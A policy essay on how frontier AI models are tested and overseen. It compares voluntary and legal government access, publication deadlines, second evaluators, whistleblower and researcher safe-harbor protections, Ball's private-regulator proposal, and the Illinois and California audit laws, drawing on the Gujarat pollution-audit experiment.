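Suppose government testers find, on day 0, a way around the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping people make a dangerous pathogen. The method works in most attempts, and the developer plans to release the model on day 14.

Under voluntary access, the testers tell the developer what they found on day 1. By day 10, the developer has added a filter that blocks the original method but not every variation on it. The testers have four days to try the new version, and they may warn a minister or a security agency. On day 14, the company releases the model with a system card that credits government testers with helping to improve its safeguards. American state laws require large developers to publish a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk at release (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but a company might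 argue that this doesn't cover the government's test. A hospital that buys the model doesn't know about the flaw, so it can't ask whether the filter fully fixed it.

Suppose the testers had a legal right of access that covered unreleased models. They could demand a version with the filters switched off, insist on checking the repair, and press the developer without worrying about losing access to its next model. They might even get the release postponed. All this could well make the model safer. But the public would still read the same system card on day 14, because the law would not require officials to pass on what they learned. If officials blocked the release, customers would notice that the model was late without necessarily learning why.

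Each row of the table adds another design to those above it, except that legal access replaces voluntary access. The law is assumed to require a summary 30 days after release and a government reply 60 days after that.

| Design | Who learns of the failure before release | When the public learns of it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Testers, the developer, perhaps ministers and security agencies | When an insider chooses to publish, or never | Insiders, in private |
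| Legal access | The same people, plus any outside experts whom officials appoint under a duty of secrecy | When an insider chooses to publish, or never | Insiders, in private but with more power |
| Publication duty | Also the person who reviews the redactions | Day 44 at the latest, unless the reviewer grants a dated extension | Anyone, after publication |
| Protected director | Also a legislative committee, in confidence | Day 44, even if a minister wants to wait | The committee can question the director before release |
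| Reformed panel | Also the panel's members | Day 44, with any minority opinion; the government replies by day 104 | Panel members before release, with their objections published later |
| Funded representatives | Also the representatives | Day 44, with their objections and the evaluator's answers | The representatives before release, to the evaluator and then a court |

The publication duty makes the biggest difference to the public, but it comes too late to affect the launch. By day 44, thousands of businesses may be using the model. They can still change supplier, and MPs can ask why the testers accepted a partial repair.

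The representatives can object before the release. One might read the records on day 2 and ask on day 5 to delay the release until the filter also stops the variations. The evaluator has to answer her in writing, and she can ask a court for an urgent hearing. She may lose, perhaps because the remaining variations need more skill than most attackers have. Her objection and the answer would still be published on day 44, when other experts could judge who was right.

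A fixed deadline could also cause harm. If the filter still had holes on day 44, attackers would learn even from a summary without the method that it was worth searching for them. The reviewer could extend the deadline to day 74, but she would have to announce that she was withholding a finding and accept some risk that people would guess which model it concerned.

### A second evaluator and legal protection for dissenters

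Any of these safeguards can fail if one body misses a flaw or its staff conceal it. A second evaluator that reports to a different authority partly reduces this risk. Britain's AISI unintentionally served as such a backup in 2026. It published harsh findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, three months after the White House had reportedly halted reports from CAISI, its American counterpart. If CAISI had been the only government tester, the public might have learned nothing from government testing.

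The insurance was weak because the White House could also interrupt AISI's access to American models. A dependable second evaluator would need its own legal right to access the model and its own right to publish. It would also compete with the first for a small number of skilled testers, and developers would have to answer similar questions twice. The second body could reduce this work by repeating only a random sample of the first one's tests.

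A tester or an engineer may know about a problem that no institution has reported. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text bars developers from punishing employees who tell state or federal authorities, or certain superiors, about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this goes further than California's law and that New York's has no whistleblower provisions.

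The Illinois section covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures. By contrast, the EU's whistleblower directive, which applies to breaches of the AI Act, can protect someone who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if that person reasonably believes the danger is imminent.

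Laws that cover only developers' employees don't help a government tester whose report is withheld. British law protects workers, including most civil servants, who tell the right body about a danger to health or a breach of a legal obligation. It does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as leaking secret material can be. A legal duty to publish reports by a deadline would make this protection more useful. A minister who held back a report past the deadline would be breaking a legal obligation, and a tester could report the breach without revealing the finding.

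Outside researchers often break a company's terms of service when they probe a model, and the company can close their accounts or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Developers reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. An independent body could vet applicants, so that a company couldn't reserve the protection for people it liked. The protection wouldn't give researchers access to models they couldn't already use.

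### Private governance as a rival design

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption behind all the designs so far that a public body should oversee developers. A central regulator of a complicated technology has to rely on the companies' expertise, and it can come to share their view through ordinary contact, without corruption. Ball worries even more about capture by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down.

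Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators. Each would publish safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. In return, a certified developer could not be liable in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) when a customer misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He thinks that competing regulators would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and keep their rules simpler.

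Competition might also encourage leniency, since developers would choose their regulator and could presumably switch. To deter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a private regulator that ignored its clients' failings. Every developer it had certified would then lose protection at once, so a careful company would avoid a regulator with careless clients.

The commission might hesitate to carry out that threat, which would leave a lenient regulator in place. There are only a handful of leading developers, so a private regulator could have half of them as clients, and revoking its licence would expose all of those companies to lawsuits because of one client's conduct. A regulator with so few possible clients could also lose much of its income if one left, so it would depend on developers just as AISI depends on them for voluntary access. Ball does not require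 developers to fund the regulators and expects philanthropists to be interested, but a regulator funded by a donor would still need clients. He acknowledges the problem of independence from industry and suggests that staff sell their shares and that people who recently worked for developers stay off the regulators' boards.

His plan would also leave the public dependent on what the private regulators chose to disclose. They would have to publish their standards, which outsiders could compare, but his outline doesn't explicitly require them to publish audit findings. Freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover private bodies either.

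### Who picks and pays the auditor

Illinois is the only American state that requires private audits, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre also reported that technology companies lobbied fiercely in Illinois, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part.

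California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, is closer to Ball's plan. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored an earlier version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law creates a voluntary framework, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). It does not include the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

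The table relies on the engrossed Illinois text and on the signed California text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer may pay, at reasonable market rates |
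| Can payment depend on the result? | No | No |
| Does the state approve auditors? | No, though they must be competent and have no other financial interest in the developer | A state agency designates qualified "independent verification organizations" and can suspend them |
| What must be disclosed? | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit | The auditor reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on audit results |

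Illinois gives the public more information than California does, but California screens auditors more carefully. In both states the developer chooses its auditor and can choose another one the next year. A ban on paying for a particular result doesn't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again. The Illinois audit is also narrower than a government safety test. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, and might never try to break the model's safeguards.

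A second California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and let the public report misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the registry at $5 million to $10 million a year.

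An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who picks and pays auditors matters a great deal. Factories there had to undergo pollution audits and hired the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their pollution readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

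The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure a second time than a company's compliance with its own safety framework, and AI has far fewer qualified auditors to assign. But Illinois could try the same approach without a new tax. The engrossed bill already makes large developers share the cost of administering the law, and legislators could add the auditors' fees to that cost and let the state choose the auditors.
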